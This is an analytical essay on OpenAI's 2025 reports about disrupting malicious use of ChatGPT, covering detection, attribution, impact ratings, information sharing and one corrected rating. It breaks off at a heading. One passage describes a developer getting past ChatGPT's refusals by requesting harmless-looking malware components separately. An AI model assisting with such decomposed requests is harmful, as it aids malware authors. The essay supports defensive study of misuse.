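# OpenAI's 2025 reports on malicious use of ChatGPT: methods, disclosure and outside reception

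## How did OpenAI find and ban the accounts?

OpenAI publishes threat reports on how people have misused ChatGPT and what it did in response. The first, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), appeared in February 2024 and described how OpenAI, working with Microsoft, had closed the accounts of five hacking groups with ties to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. That May, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) extended the reporting to organised attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI calls the people or groups behind such activity threat actors, whether or not anyone knows who they are.

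OpenAI published three reports in 2025. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) had eight case studies, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) had ten. The October report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), had seven case-study sections and listed a total of over 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024. That total is a loose measure because OpenAI does not define what it counts as a network. One October section covers scam operations from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria together, and another covers several individual users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies.

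Members of OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, which is made up of analysts, investigators and security engineers, wrote the three reports. Ben Nimmo, the team's principal investigator, is listed first on each, with four authors named in February, five in June and seven in October. Nimmo had been a journalist and a NATO press officer, and had led threat intelligence at Meta, before he joined OpenAI in February 2024. *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn’t trust kettles in US hotels*, Zakrzewski's October 2024 profile in the Washington Post, counted him among only a handful of people who investigated threats full-time at OpenAI, far fewer than at Meta. The 2025 reports do not give the team's size.

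### What the company can see

In 2024, the security news site CyberScoop quoted Nimmo and his colleague Michael Flossman as saying that threat actors usually come to ChatGPT partway through an operation, after they have email addresses and social media accounts but before they release finished posts or malware. Email and internet providers see the earlier stage, and social media platforms see the later one.

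OpenAI can read what a user types and what the model returns, which the reports call completions. It also holds account data, such as the email address used to register, and knows when and in what language people prompt. In the February case "Peer Review", for example, the accounts prompted in Chinese during mainland Chinese business hours, and the volume and variety of their prompts suggested manual typing rather than automation.

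Users also give ChatGPT information that a platform would not otherwise get. In one June case, the operators of a likely Chinese influence operation had ChatGPT write a performance review of their own work, including timelines, target platforms and instructions for maintaining the fake accounts. Scammers pasted in their victims' replies. OpenAI argues that threat actors who use AI at every step of their work also expose every step, and the cases support this, at least for people who were careless about what they pasted.

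OpenAI cannot see what happens to text or code after it leaves ChatGPT. People using the "Peer Review" accounts debugged code for a tool that, by their own description, monitored social media for protests and reported to Chinese authorities. The code listed a Meta model as the tool's engine, and OpenAI could not tell whether, how or where anyone ran it. The June report includes draft letters to a US senator that may or may not have been sent. In the February romance scam, the chats mentioned thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not see whether any money moved. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a public conversation with the CNN journalist Jim Sciutto, Nimmo compared this limited view to a flashlight that somebody sometimes shines for a moment on a set of activity.

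Investigators fill part of the gap by searching the open web for text that matches ChatGPT's output, though this doesn't help with private messages. They found Spanish-language articles this way on Peruvian, Mexican and Ecuadorian news sites, often published the same day ChatGPT produced them. An Iranian operator appeared to have reworded articles before publishing them, so the investigators used OpenAI's own models to compare the original and published versions. The comparison suggested that the articles had been rewritten.

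### Where the leads came from

Two of the published cases began with tips from Meta. In February OpenAI reported that one tip had led it to accounts translating chats between Urdu and English for a "task scam", in which the victim gets a well-paid online job and then must pay a fee to withdraw the earnings. In June the other tip led OpenAI to "Uncle Spam", a China-origin operation that wrote posts on both sides of American arguments, especially over tariffs, and made logos for invented groups of US veterans. Meta had been following the people behind it for years and had published a report on them in 2022.

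A tip from an unnamed "trusted industry partner" led OpenAI to the February accounts with possible links to North Korean hacking groups.

The June case "ScopeCreep" is the clearest example of OpenAI finding misuse by itself. A Russian-speaking developer was using ChatGPT to help build malicious software and took some care to avoid notice. OpenAI credits the discovery to "our scaled cyber abuse detection process" without giving details. Presumably, software screens traffic in bulk and people look at what it flags. That would fit Zakrzewski's 2024 account of Nimmo's working day, which began with checking the suspicious activity that automated tools had collected overnight.

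Luck also helped. The "Wrong Number" scammers, who probably worked from Cambodia, texted a job offer generated by ChatGPT to what looked like a random set of British mobile numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. OpenAI doesn't explicitly say that this message started the inquiry, though it named the operation in honour of "the initial SMS". Before the October report, an investigator received another scam text, this time sent to American numbers, and stayed in contact long enough to watch half a dozen fake investors chat among themselves on WhatsApp. The scammers had translated the entire conversation from Chinese in one block. Nimmo told Sciutto that such texts reach the team periodically because scam networks work through very long lists of phone numbers.

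OpenAI does not explain what prompted the investigation in most of the 25 case-study sections, so the few origins it does state cannot show how much of the work depends on outside help. Those few may overrepresent tips from peers, because a company has good reason to thank peers so that they keep sending tips, and less reason to reveal how it detects malicious users.

### From a lead to a ban

"Wrong Number" describes the next steps most fully. The investigators matched one text message to a ChatGPT account, then found related users translating short messages between Chinese and English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. The investigators used AI translation to read these messages. The same supposed employers appeared in separate conversations, including a scooter-rental firm and an advertising agency, both of which members of the public had already reported as scams.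 The messages followed a routine that the team labelled the ping (a cold approach), the zing (a burst of excitement or fear) and the sting (the demand for money). OpenAI then banned the accounts.

Investigators expand a case by finding what accounts have in common. In "Peer Review", the link was the monitoring tool. One account wrote sales pitches for it, and another debugged code that seemed meant to run it. In "High Five", an operation in the Philippines that praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and attacked Vice-President Sara Duterte, the users asked ChatGPT for publicity material that highlighted five TikTok channels they had set up. The investigators found the channels on TikTok, along with dozens of accounts that only posted ChatGPT's comments under the videos.

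OpenAI bans accounts when their activity violates its usage policies and, where appropriate, shares what it learned with partners, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025), the 7 October web announcement of that month's report. It does not need to know who the users are. In both February and June, OpenAI banned people running fraudulent job applications while admitting that it could not determine their locations or nationalities.

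### The gray zone

Much of this activity looks ordinary in isolation. OpenAI wrote in October that a "meaningful share" of it falls into a gray zone of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Its examples were translating a text, modifying code and creating a website. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to allocate desks and dormitory beds. Korean-speaking users whom OpenAI banned for developing malware had asked for help with debugging and browser extensions, as many legitimate programmers do.

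The model's refusals do not fully prevent misuse. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so one Russian-speaking developer asked for harmless-looking components that could be assembled elsewhere. A filter that judges each prompt by itself must either allow such requests or block many honest users.

OpenAI looks at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". The fraudulent job applicants in the February report show why this works. They asked for résumés tailored to job advertisements for a series of people who did not exist, then for other invented people to vouch for them. After being hired, they asked for excuses for never appearing on a video call. Any one of these requests could be innocent, but it is hard to think of an honest explanation for all of them together.

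The method requires a person or software to look across a user's conversations and across accounts, which is contentious in itself. It can also lead to mistakes in ambiguous cases. "High Five" came from a commercial marketing company, and a minority of its completions were ordinary marketing copy. Short comments praising a president could have come from a volunteer or a paid copywriter. The deception was in posting them under the names of people with no friends and hardly any followers, which OpenAI could establish only by looking at TikTok and Facebook. When a user's output never appears in public, investigators have to judge intent from the prompts alone.

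### What OpenAI did not disclose

The 2025 reports do not show how often OpenAI misjudges accounts. They give no figures for mistaken bans, appeals or the outcomes of appeals. OpenAI refers repeatedly to its "AI-powered tools" but does not explain how they work, which models they use or how often a flagged account turns out to be harmless. It also does not say how much suspicion it needs to open an investigation or how much evidence it needs to close an account. The 2024 report gave slightly more detail on one point, stating that investigators used the company's models to pursue leads, analyse how adversaries used the service and assess their aims.

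OpenAI usually does not even say how many accounts it banned. It counted five in its February case on Iranian influence operations and "dozens" in the job-application scheme, but elsewhere it refers to "a cluster", "a small network" or "a number of" accounts. A yearly count of bans, appeals and reversals would not help anyone evade detection, whereas published thresholds would show threat actors how much they can get away with. Without such a count, the case studies are a selection of successes from a pool of unknown size. OpenAI conceded in its first report that it could not stop every instance of misuse.

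### What a ban achieved

Banned users often came back. After OpenAI closed the first "High Five" accounts, it believed, based on technical and behavioural signs, that the same people tried several times to return. OpenAI does not say how successful these attempts were.

OpenAI first banned accounts linked to STORM-2035, an influence operation that probably originates in Iran, in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), the operation was then posting comments through more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram, and publishing articles on five websites. The February 2025 report described more accounts producing material for sites that researchers had connected to STORM-2035. By June the operation had returned again, which OpenAI calls recidivism, and its public comments appeared only on X, where a typical post drew 150 to 350 views and no likes.

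The bans may have worn the operation down. Another possibility is that investigators found only part of a larger operation, since OpenAI says the returning operators seem to have made more effort to keep their different lines of work separate. The numbers are consistent with both explanations.

A ban on ChatGPT accounts can leave an operation's social media accounts active. In "Nine—emdash Line", a likely Chinese operation described in OpenAI's October report, ChatGPT accounts wrote posts accusing Vietnam of environmental damage in the South China Sea and attacking President Marcos. After OpenAI banned them, part of the network on X kept posting until the Philippine news site Philstar.com independently discovered it and reported on it in August 2025. The Daily Tribune's *Virtual WPS warfare on X* (2025), published in Manila the same day, described what is apparently the same group: 71 bots,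 most with no followers, that had posted almost 1,000 identical or similarly worded messages between November 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI does not date its ban, so outsiders cannot tell whether the posting slowed afterwards. Only X could remove the accounts on its platform, and by October it had suspended many of them.

The best evidence that a ban can disrupt an operation is a single case that Nimmo described to Sciutto without naming it, apparently the operation OpenAI had called "A2Z". After OpenAI banned it in mid-2024 and blocked a couple of attempts to return, its social media accounts fell silent for about ten weeks. That is a substantial interruption, but OpenAI cannot rule out other causes. The accounts then resumed posting with text from another source. Months later Anthropic, a rival AI company, reported that it had also caught and banned the operation. The Russian operation "Stop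 News" adapted too. It returned to ChatGPT after a 2024 ban, asked for far fewer images than before, and used the model to write scripts and prompts for videos that it seems to have made with other companies' tools.

Access restrictions are a weak barrier. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, but the likely Chinese users described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reached it through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. A ban makes one supplier harder to use, so it does more to hinder a scam centre that needs ChatGPT to talk to its victims than an influence operation that can get its slogans from another model.

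Banning an account also makes it harder for OpenAI to see what the user does next. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The campaign apparently went ahead without its help, and OpenAI found out because the user later returned and asked ChatGPT to edit the progress reports.

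## How did OpenAI decide who was responsible and how far an operation spread?

OpenAI can ban an account without knowing who uses it, but in most of its case studies it also judges who that was, which investigators call attribution. In 2025, OpenAI organised 23 of its 25 case-study sections under four headings, starting with attribution: actor (who was probably behind the accounts), behaviour (how they worked), completions (what ChatGPT wrote for them) and impact (what seems to have come of it). The two exceptions, both in October, are the sections on scams and on users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies.

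The first three headings closely follow the framework in Camille François's *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019), which divided online deception into manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content, and argued that each needs its own remedy. The 2025 reports do not credit the paper, but it fairly clearly influenced them. François worked at Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, where Nimmo was director of investigations from 2019 to 2021. OpenAI also used the phrase "Actor, behavior, content" in its February 2026 report.

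OpenAI replaced "content" with "completions", which suits a company that sees text before anyone publishes it. François's framework had no heading for impact. The closest precedent for one is the ABCDE framework in a 2020 Carnegie Endowment paper, which added "degree" (how far the material spreads) and "effect" (what harm it does).

François also warned of an "immense" gap between what platforms know about actors and behaviour and what outsiders know. Few of the people who can read a published post can see who wrote it. Readers of OpenAI's reports have the same problem, so they must take much of the "actor" section on trust.

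### Grades of evidence

OpenAI does not rank its evidence for attribution, but some kinds are clearly stronger than others.

The language and timing of prompts are the weakest evidence of who was responsible, because they can suggest a region but not an employer. Mainland China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines, and the "Wrong Number" scammers prompted in Chinese while probably working from Cambodia. Operators can also change when they post. According to OpenAI, Meta found in 2022 that the people behind "Uncle Spam" usually posted during the Chinese working day. By 2025 they were asking ChatGPT for the best times to reach their audience. Prompting hours are probably a better guide than posting hours, because operators can easily schedule posts but are less likely to stay up all night prompting a chatbot.

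Users' claims about themselves are more specific, but they may be lies or boasts, especially in a sales pitch. The people behind "VAGue Focus", a likely Chinese operation, posed as journalists and consultants to collect information. They claimed to use machine learning to find influential voices and to run fake social media campaigns, but OpenAI found nine X accounts and one website.

A match between ChatGPT's output and a public post links a ChatGPT account to an operation, and a long match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But it doesn't show who controls the channel or website where the text appeared. In "Helgoland Bite", an apparently Russian operation aimed at Germany's 2025 election, text from ChatGPT appeared in a Telegram channel, and a website in the pro-Russian Pravda network regularly copied that channel word for word. An investigator who started from the website would find a perfect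 match and could wrongly conclude that its owners used ChatGPT.

How strongly an overlap with other firms' findings supports an attribution depends on what overlaps. In the job-application cases, it was mainly the method. The applicants behaved like those in schemes that Microsoft and Google had connected to North Korea. Other fraudsters can copy a method, particularly after companies have published descriptions of it. And if the first firm was wrong about who was responsible, a second firm that relies on its finding will repeat the mistake and appear to confirm it.

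Shared infrastructure and email addresses are usually the strongest evidence. In one October case, OpenAI found that at least one ChatGPT account used an email address that, according to other researchers, had also sent phishing messages. Either the same people were probably involved or somebody had taken over the address. Infrastructure can still be ambiguous evidence because hackers share and rent it. In June, OpenAI banned accounts that used infrastructure related to two China-linked hacking groups, Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda, without saying which accounts belonged to which group.

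### "Sponsored Discontent"

In the February case "Sponsored Discontent", OpenAI drew on several kinds of evidence. It banned accounts that prompted in Chinese, mostly during mainland business hours. Among other things, the accounts generated short English comments attacking Cai Xia, a dissident who once taught at the Central Party School of the Chinese Communist Party. X accounts posing as Indians and Americans posted these comments. This activity looked like the work of "Spamouflage", a long-running Chinese influence operation, and OpenAI admits that it might have reached that conclusion if it had seen nothing else.

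The accounts had ChatGPT translate and expand public Chinese-language articles into long Spanish ones about American homelessness, fentanyl, tariffs and political violence. Investigators listed 19 that they had matched to news sites: 14 in Peru, two each in Mexico and Ecuador, and one in Spain. The sites often ran an article on the day ChatGPT produced it, which left little time for an unconnected person to find and reuse the text. Almost all the sites credited the same person, and some linked that person to a company called Jilin Yousen Culture Communication Co, Ltd. The Peruvian site Wapa labelled one article "patrocinado" (sponsored). A user also asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation.

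Each piece of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. The language and hours suggest China, the matched texts connect the accounts to the articles, the byline points to a company, and the label and receipts suggest how the articles got into print. But a byline can be false, and OpenAI says only that it believes the company is Chinese. More importantly, none of this shows who was paying, or whether the company had a client at all. OpenAI called the accounts "likely China-origin" and did not say that the Chinese government was behind them, and the evidence supports little more than that.

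### Where OpenAI stopped short

OpenAI was more reluctant to assign responsibility in an October case about Korean-speaking users who sought help with malware and drafted phishing emails. Its investigators had found indicators (traces such as web domains or file fingerprints) that overlapped with a report by the security company Trellix on phishing aimed at South Korean diplomatic missions. The users' active hours fit the time zones of China and Korea. OpenAI said this was consistent with what security researchers know of North Korean groups, but that it was "not able to independently make an attribution". CyberScoop also noted that OpenAI had made no formal attribution.

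OpenAI's caution about linking the accounts to North Korea is reasonable, because South Koreans speak the same language in the same time zone and OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in Trellix's report. The overlap connected the accounts to the activity Trellix had described, but OpenAI would have been relying on others to attribute that activity to North Korea.

The February report went slightly further, for reasons that are harder to see. It called some accounts "potentially associated" with North Korean groups, partly because their methods resembled those of one group and partly because a "credible source" had linked an actor to another group. OpenAI does not explain what evidence it requires before suggesting such a link. In the October case it also noted that it blocks access from North Korea, but that is weak evidence either way, since users can work abroad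 or disguise their location.

In the June case "Sneer Review", a user told ChatGPT that they worked for China's Propaganda Department. The operation's most distinctive activity was repeated criticism of a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI reported the user's claim but said it had no independent evidence for it. Nobody could tell from a chat log alone whether the user was telling the truth, boasting or role-playing.

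OpenAI could test other things the users had written. The users' performance review of their own work closely matched the accounts' behaviour on social media, so it is believable as a description of the work, but it doesn't identify the employer. The users also generated an essay, in the style of an official document, on self-discipline for members of China's public security organisations. If the essay is a clue to where they worked, it suggests the police rather than the Propaganda Department.

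### One account, two Iranian operations

In February, OpenAI banned five ChatGPT accounts used to write for websites and X accounts already tied to Iranian influence operations. Four were used for outlets that researchers had connected to STORM-2035. The fifth was used to write French texts for another STORM-2035 website and English articles for a site belonging to the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), an operation that Reuters had exposed in 2018. Earlier reporting had treated STORM-2035 and IUVM as separate.

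This operator seemed to reword articles before publishing them, so the link depended partly on the comparison by OpenAI's models. The models assessed "semantic similarity", or how close two texts are in meaning rather than wording, and rated the published version "highly likely" to be a rewrite.

OpenAI does not say how often such a comparison is wrong, or how the models scored unrelated articles on the same subject. Two pro-Iranian writers covering the same event would produce similar articles even if they had never met, so a good test would have included articles like these as controls.

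Even if the match is right, one shared account is weak evidence that the operations were working together. The user could have been a freelancer with two clients, or two people could have shared a login. OpenAI called the overlap "small and isolated" and said it raised the question of whether the operations cooperated, possibly through one operator working for both. It also noted that some of the accounts more often asked for help with materials for teaching English and Spanish. This is consistent with earlier public reports that attributed Iranian activity to people with a background in teaching English, but many innocent users would ask for the same help.

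### What "likely" means

The 2025 reports often use words such as "likely", "potentially" and "appeared" without defining them. Some intelligence agencies tie such terms to ranges of probability, but OpenAI doesn't, and it uses them too inconsistently for readers to infer the ranges. In the June report, for example, the case study on STORM-2035 describes the operation as "likely" linked to Iran, while the introduction refers to influence attempts "potentially linked with Russia and Iran". The introduction also describes "High Five" as "apparently from the Philippines", but the section on that operation calls it "Philippines-origin" without qualification.

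The October report adds "highly likely" for a scam centre in Myanmar and "very likely" for an investment scam from Nigeria. Presumably both are stronger than "likely", but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much, or whether they differ from each other. "Origin" refers to where the people probably were, so a company, a government office and a lone enthusiast in the same city would all have the same origin. Journalists had to decide how much of this hedging to keep.

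### The Breakout Scale

For influence operations, OpenAI used the "impact" section to rate how far the material had spread. It used the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised while at Graphika and set out in 2020 in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. Nimmo developed it further in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2022). The rating depends mainly on how many platforms carry an operation's material and how many communities see it. A community is a group of like-minded people who get news from a common source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. The six categories are:

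1. The operation stays on one platform and in one community.
2. It appears on several platforms without leaving its original community, or reaches several communities on a single platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media report its material uncritically, whether or not they endorse it.
5. Celebrities, including politicians and influencers with large followings, amplify it.
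6. It brings about a policy response or other concrete action, or poses a credible risk of doing so. The 2020 version also counts calls for violence.

In the Carnegie Endowment essay, Nimmo deliberately wrote that the Breakout Scale measures "potential impact". Investigators can apply it while an operation is still running because they don't need to know whether the operation changed anyone's mind. OpenAI drops the word "potential" in its reports and says the scale assesses "impact". EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) found that most such frameworks don't clearly distinguish potential effects from actual ones. EU DisinfoLab also praised the Breakout Scale as one of only two frameworks with clear instructions and thresholds, the other being its own index.

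OpenAI gave 11 ratings in 2025:

| Report | Operation | Category | OpenAI's qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | "Sponsored Discontent" | 4 | Could not measure readers' engagement |
| February | Accounts linked to IUVM and STORM-2035 | 2 | Low end |
| February | Ghana election | 2 | Much of the engagement probably fake |
| June | "Sneer Review" | 3 | Low end, and only if likes and views were genuine |
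| June | "High Five" | 2 | Viewing figures unreliable |
| June | "VAGue Focus" | 2 | Low end; public activity only |
| June | "Helgoland Bite" | 2 | Towards the upper end |
| June | "Uncle Spam" | 2 | Followers possibly fake |
| June | STORM-2035 | 1 | Posts on X only |
| October | "Stop News" | 2 | Revised down from 3 in 2024 after outside research |
| October | "Nine—emdash Line" | 2 | Most replies and reposts came from its own accounts |

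Eight of the 11 operations are in Category 2, so the scale barely separates them, and OpenAI resorts to "low end" and "upper end", which are not part of Nimmo's definitions. Small differences in category can also be misleading. OpenAI gave STORM-2035 a 1 in June because its new posts appeared only on X. That is below the low 2 it gave the Iranian accounts in February, although both got hardly any engagement.

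Nimmo, who invented the scale, is also the first-listed author of all three reports. He should know how to apply it, but the reports mention no second rating by anyone outside OpenAI.

### Discounting fake engagement

An operation can buy followers and write its own replies, so raw counts of either may be useless for measuring its reach. OpenAI was unusually well placed to correct for this in the Ghana case. ChatGPT accounts were used to support Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia in the 2024 presidential election through a supposed youth group, "Empowering Ghana". OpenAI linked the activity to DigitSol, a company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates.

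Many of the group's Instagram posts had 30 to 32 comments, all in Bawumia's favour. The operators regularly had ChatGPT write comments in sets of 30, and investigators sometimes found all 30 under a single post. On those posts, at most two comments might have come from real people. An outsider looking at Instagram would have had good reason to be suspicious, but could not have known how many of the comments ChatGPT had written.

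The group's Instagram account had around 900,000 followers, and Instagram's transparency settings showed that 54% of them also followed one particular account about Australian legislation. It is unlikely that half a million people were interested in both subjects. On X, the group had 1,535 followers. OpenAI concluded that the Instagram following was probably inflated, found no pickup by mainstream media, and put the operation in Category 2.

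The method only partly worked for "Sneer Review". OpenAI saw users generate 220 comments for a TikTok video that displayed 199, so most of the visible comments were probably theirs. But the operation's two TikTok videos also had 25,000 likes between them, and posts by its main X account typically had around 10,000 views. OpenAI could not tell from prompts where the likes and views came from, so it said it would lower the operation's Category 3 rating if more signs of fakery emerged.

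### Does "Sponsored Discontent" belong in Category 4?

OpenAI gave its highest rating to "Sponsored Discontent", which it put in Category 4 "because of the wide readership of the Latin American news websites". It acknowledged that it could not independently establish how much engagement the articles received. A popular website can carry an article that almost nobody opens, so the sites' readership is a weak reason for the rating.

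A better argument for the rating is that the scale requires only that mainstream media carry the material to new audiences without challenging it, and doesn't require a count of readers. One of Nimmo's examples in the Carnegie Endowment essay is "Indian Chronicles", an operation that repeatedly got its articles into the Indian news agency ANI. The Spanish articles ran in established outlets such as La República in Peru and El Universal in Mexico, apparently as written, so they fit Category 4 on a literal reading of the scale.

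The "sponsored" label raises doubts about the Category 4 rating. Nimmo ranks media pickup highly because an outlet gives an operation its reach and, if it takes the material at face value, its credibility. An operation that pays for space gets the reach, but readers who see the label have reason to discount the credibility. Paid placement also shows that the operation had a budget, not that its message had spread from one group of people to another. OpenAI identified the label on only one article and could not say how many of the others were paid for. If most were, the rating overstates the operation's success.

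Two ratings would also have been more accurate than the single 4 OpenAI gave the whole operation. Nimmo advises treating a long campaign as a series of moments, each with its own category. Only the articles reached the mainstream press, while the comments about Cai Xia got minimal engagement and would have rated a 1 or 2. The 4 is defensible as a warning about a new tactic, since OpenAI had not previously seen a Chinese operation place long articles in the Latin American press, but it is not evidence that the articles influenced anyone.

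The scale can also rate an operation too low. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works well for operations that need to go viral but poorly for others. Anthropic made a similar point in April 2025, when it called for new ways to assess operations that build relationships with their targets. The users behind "VAGue Focus," for example, translated offers of $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic policy, and offers to pay for classified documents. A single reply from the right official could have mattered more than a million views. OpenAI rated only the public posts, at the low end of Category 2, and said it had too little evidence to assess the rest.

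## What did OpenAI share, and what could outsiders check?

In February 2025 OpenAI argued that an AI company's findings about threat actors are most valuable when the company shares them with web hosts, software developers, social media companies and researchers who work from public material. In practice, OpenAI shared very different amounts of information with the public, other companies and governments.

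### Who received what

OpenAI published narratives, screenshots and a few details that outsiders could check. For "Sponsored Discontent", it listed the headlines and outlets of all 19 articles it had matched to ChatGPT. It named one web domain in the Ghana case, four websites in the Iranian case, and a company or a Telegram channel in some other cases. In the cyber cases, OpenAI described how the hackers worked, but none of the 2025 case studies lists the file fingerprints or server addresses that a network administrator would search for.

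In June, and in all three of its October cyber cases, OpenAI wrote that it had shared "relevant indicators" with partners, apparently other companies. It did not name the partners or say what kind of indicators they received.

OpenAI's reports are least clear about what it shared with governments. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had informed "authorities" in four cases: the two on fraudulent job applicants and the February romance and task scams. It did not name the authorities or their countries. The information could have been a list of web domains or a transcript of somebody's chats, a difference that matters a good deal to users. None of the 2025 case studies on influence operations mentions a government recipient, though there may have been one. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) had reported sharing indicators about a Russian influence operation with authorities.

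### What came of the sharing

The clearest result comes from the February case on accounts possibly linked to North Korean hackers. While debugging code with ChatGPT, a user revealed web addresses hosting malicious programs that security vendors did not seem to know about. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and afterwards "a number of vendors" reliably detected the files. This probably protected people who had never heard of OpenAI's report. But OpenAI did not name the service or the vendors, or publish the addresses, so outsiders cannot look up the files and confirm that detection improved.

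OpenAI and Meta exchanged information about the February romance scam. OpenAI banned accounts used to translate flirtatious chats, often with men over 40 who worked in medicine or posted about golf, and gave its findings to other companies. Meta investigated and told OpenAI that the activity appeared to come from a "newly stood up scam compound in Cambodia". Meta apparently had better evidence of the scammers' location than OpenAI, which could read the conversations. OpenAI does not say whether anyone acted against the compound.

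In a later Cambodian case, after WhatsApp banned a scam network's fake investment groups, the operators had ChatGPT write messages blaming a competitor for falsely reporting them. One of these messages reached an OpenAI investigator whom the scammers had texted.

In "ScopeCreep", the developer spread malicious software through a public code repository that imitated a popular add-on for video games. OpenAI worked with the company hosting the repository to remove it, and said this "may have" limited the damage. OpenAI had seen no sign that the software had spread widely. The June report names the genuine add-on but not the repository, and gives no file fingerprints, so people who had already downloaded the fake could not easily check their computers.

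### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

OpenAI also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and Meta. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in AI models, threats, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had already helped brief researchers at other firms on OpenAI's threat reports, so the agreement looks like a natural way to share such findings.

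However, it defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to advanced models or to manipulate them, which doesn't cover a scammer who signs up for ChatGPT and asks for a translation. The agreement is also voluntary, open only to members, and concerned mainly with weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. Most of OpenAI's 2025 cases seem to fall outside it, as do many of the companies that could use the details, such as web hosts and phone networks. In October OpenAI described Chinese-speaking hackers who were researching how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose maker is not a member.

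The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies in July 2025. Its *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) found details of the agreement's use "unclear". About a year after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared vulnerabilities and collections of prompts that get around models' safeguards, but it gave no figures and no example of a threat actor caught as a result. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other AI companies.

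The Future of Life Institute also compared what the companies told the public. OpenAI reported on misuse most regularly, while Anthropic and Google had one report each and Meta had none on its AI models. But Anthropic also published counts of banned accounts and appeals, which OpenAI's reports lack. The institute credited OpenAI with quantifying the accounts it banned, which is generous because OpenAI rarely gave a number.

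### Public traces and outside support

Anyone who reads Spanish can search for the 19 headlines and look at the bylines to confirm that the newspapers ran the articles. This doesn't confirm that ChatGPT wrote them for someone prompting in Chinese. OpenAI did not print ChatGPT's original output beside the published versions, so readers have to trust that OpenAI matched them correctly.

When platforms remove an operation's accounts, they also leave less for outsiders to examine. X, for example, suspended many of the "Nine—emdash Line" accounts.

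Outside researchers supported parts of several cases. Philstar.com independently found some of the "Nine—emdash Line" accounts, which is good evidence that a coordinated network existed. In the October case "Phish and Scripts", OpenAI banned Chinese-speaking users whose activity overlapped with that of a hacking group. The security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had each described this group, using their own names for it. The overlap included an email address and details of the group's software. The two companies' work supports the claims about the group's existence and methods, but only OpenAI's records show what the group asked ChatGPT to do.

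In November 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported 171 fake X accounts in Ghana. This may not support OpenAI's case study on the Ghanaian election, which does not mention NewsGuard and may concern a different operation. OpenAI published no list of the X accounts it had found, so readers cannot compare them with NewsGuard's.

At the other extreme, the October section on users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies gives outsiders almost nothing to check. One user asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of certain people's travel. OpenAI called the user "likely connected to a government entity" without explaining why, and could not confirm that anyone had built the system. If genuine, the proposal would be important evidence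 about surveillance, but readers cannot tell whether it was an official plan or a contractor's speculative pitch.

### The "Stop News" correction

Outsiders showed that OpenAI was probably wrong about one operation. In October 2024 OpenAI described "Stop News", a Russian operation that ran websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain. Its social media accounts had few followers, but a school in Wales, a church in Yorkshire and an association of chambers of commerce in California seemed to have formed "information partnerships" with its British-themed sites. According to notices on the partners' websites, the news site would publicise the organisation and could engage with its members in return.

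OpenAI said it was unclear how the partnerships had come about. It still treated them as the main evidence that real people were engaging with the operation, which it put in Category 3 of the Breakout Scale.

In June 2025 VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign online interference, joined the British foreign ministry and the EU's diplomatic service in publishing a technical report on African Initiative, a Russian news agency based in Moscow (EEAS, *African initiative*, 2025). According to OpenAI, VIGINUM and open-source researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had "exploited technical flaws" in the organisations' websites to add the notices without the administrators' knowledge.

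*Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts*, a report on VIGINUM's findings by the Ugandan news outlet Bukedde, points to a likely motive. The operation's websites ran several thousand articles, mostly on harmless subjects such as cinema and sport, apparently to get other media to link to them. A notice on a school's website would provide such a link, and search engines tend to rank a site higher when reputable pages link to it.

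To its credit, OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2 in October 2025 and explained why, although the web version of the 2024 case study has no note of the change. OpenAI had treated a notice on a school's website as evidence that the school had agreed to it. The mistake seems avoidable, since OpenAI could have asked the school. It does not say whether it asked.

VIGINUM's findings supported other parts of OpenAI's account. OpenAI had thought the activity looked like the work of a marketing company, and VIGINUM concluded that African Initiative had "likely" subcontracted the operation to one. VIGINUM also found that the operation used far fewer AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI exposed it, which matches what OpenAI saw in the operators' requests.

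The correction was possible because the notices were public and OpenAI had published four of the operation's domains. Nobody outside the company could have found a similar mistake in OpenAI's reading of a chat log. The one known error among the influence operations is therefore weak evidence of how many errors the rest of the reports contain.

### Two versions of "Sneer Review"

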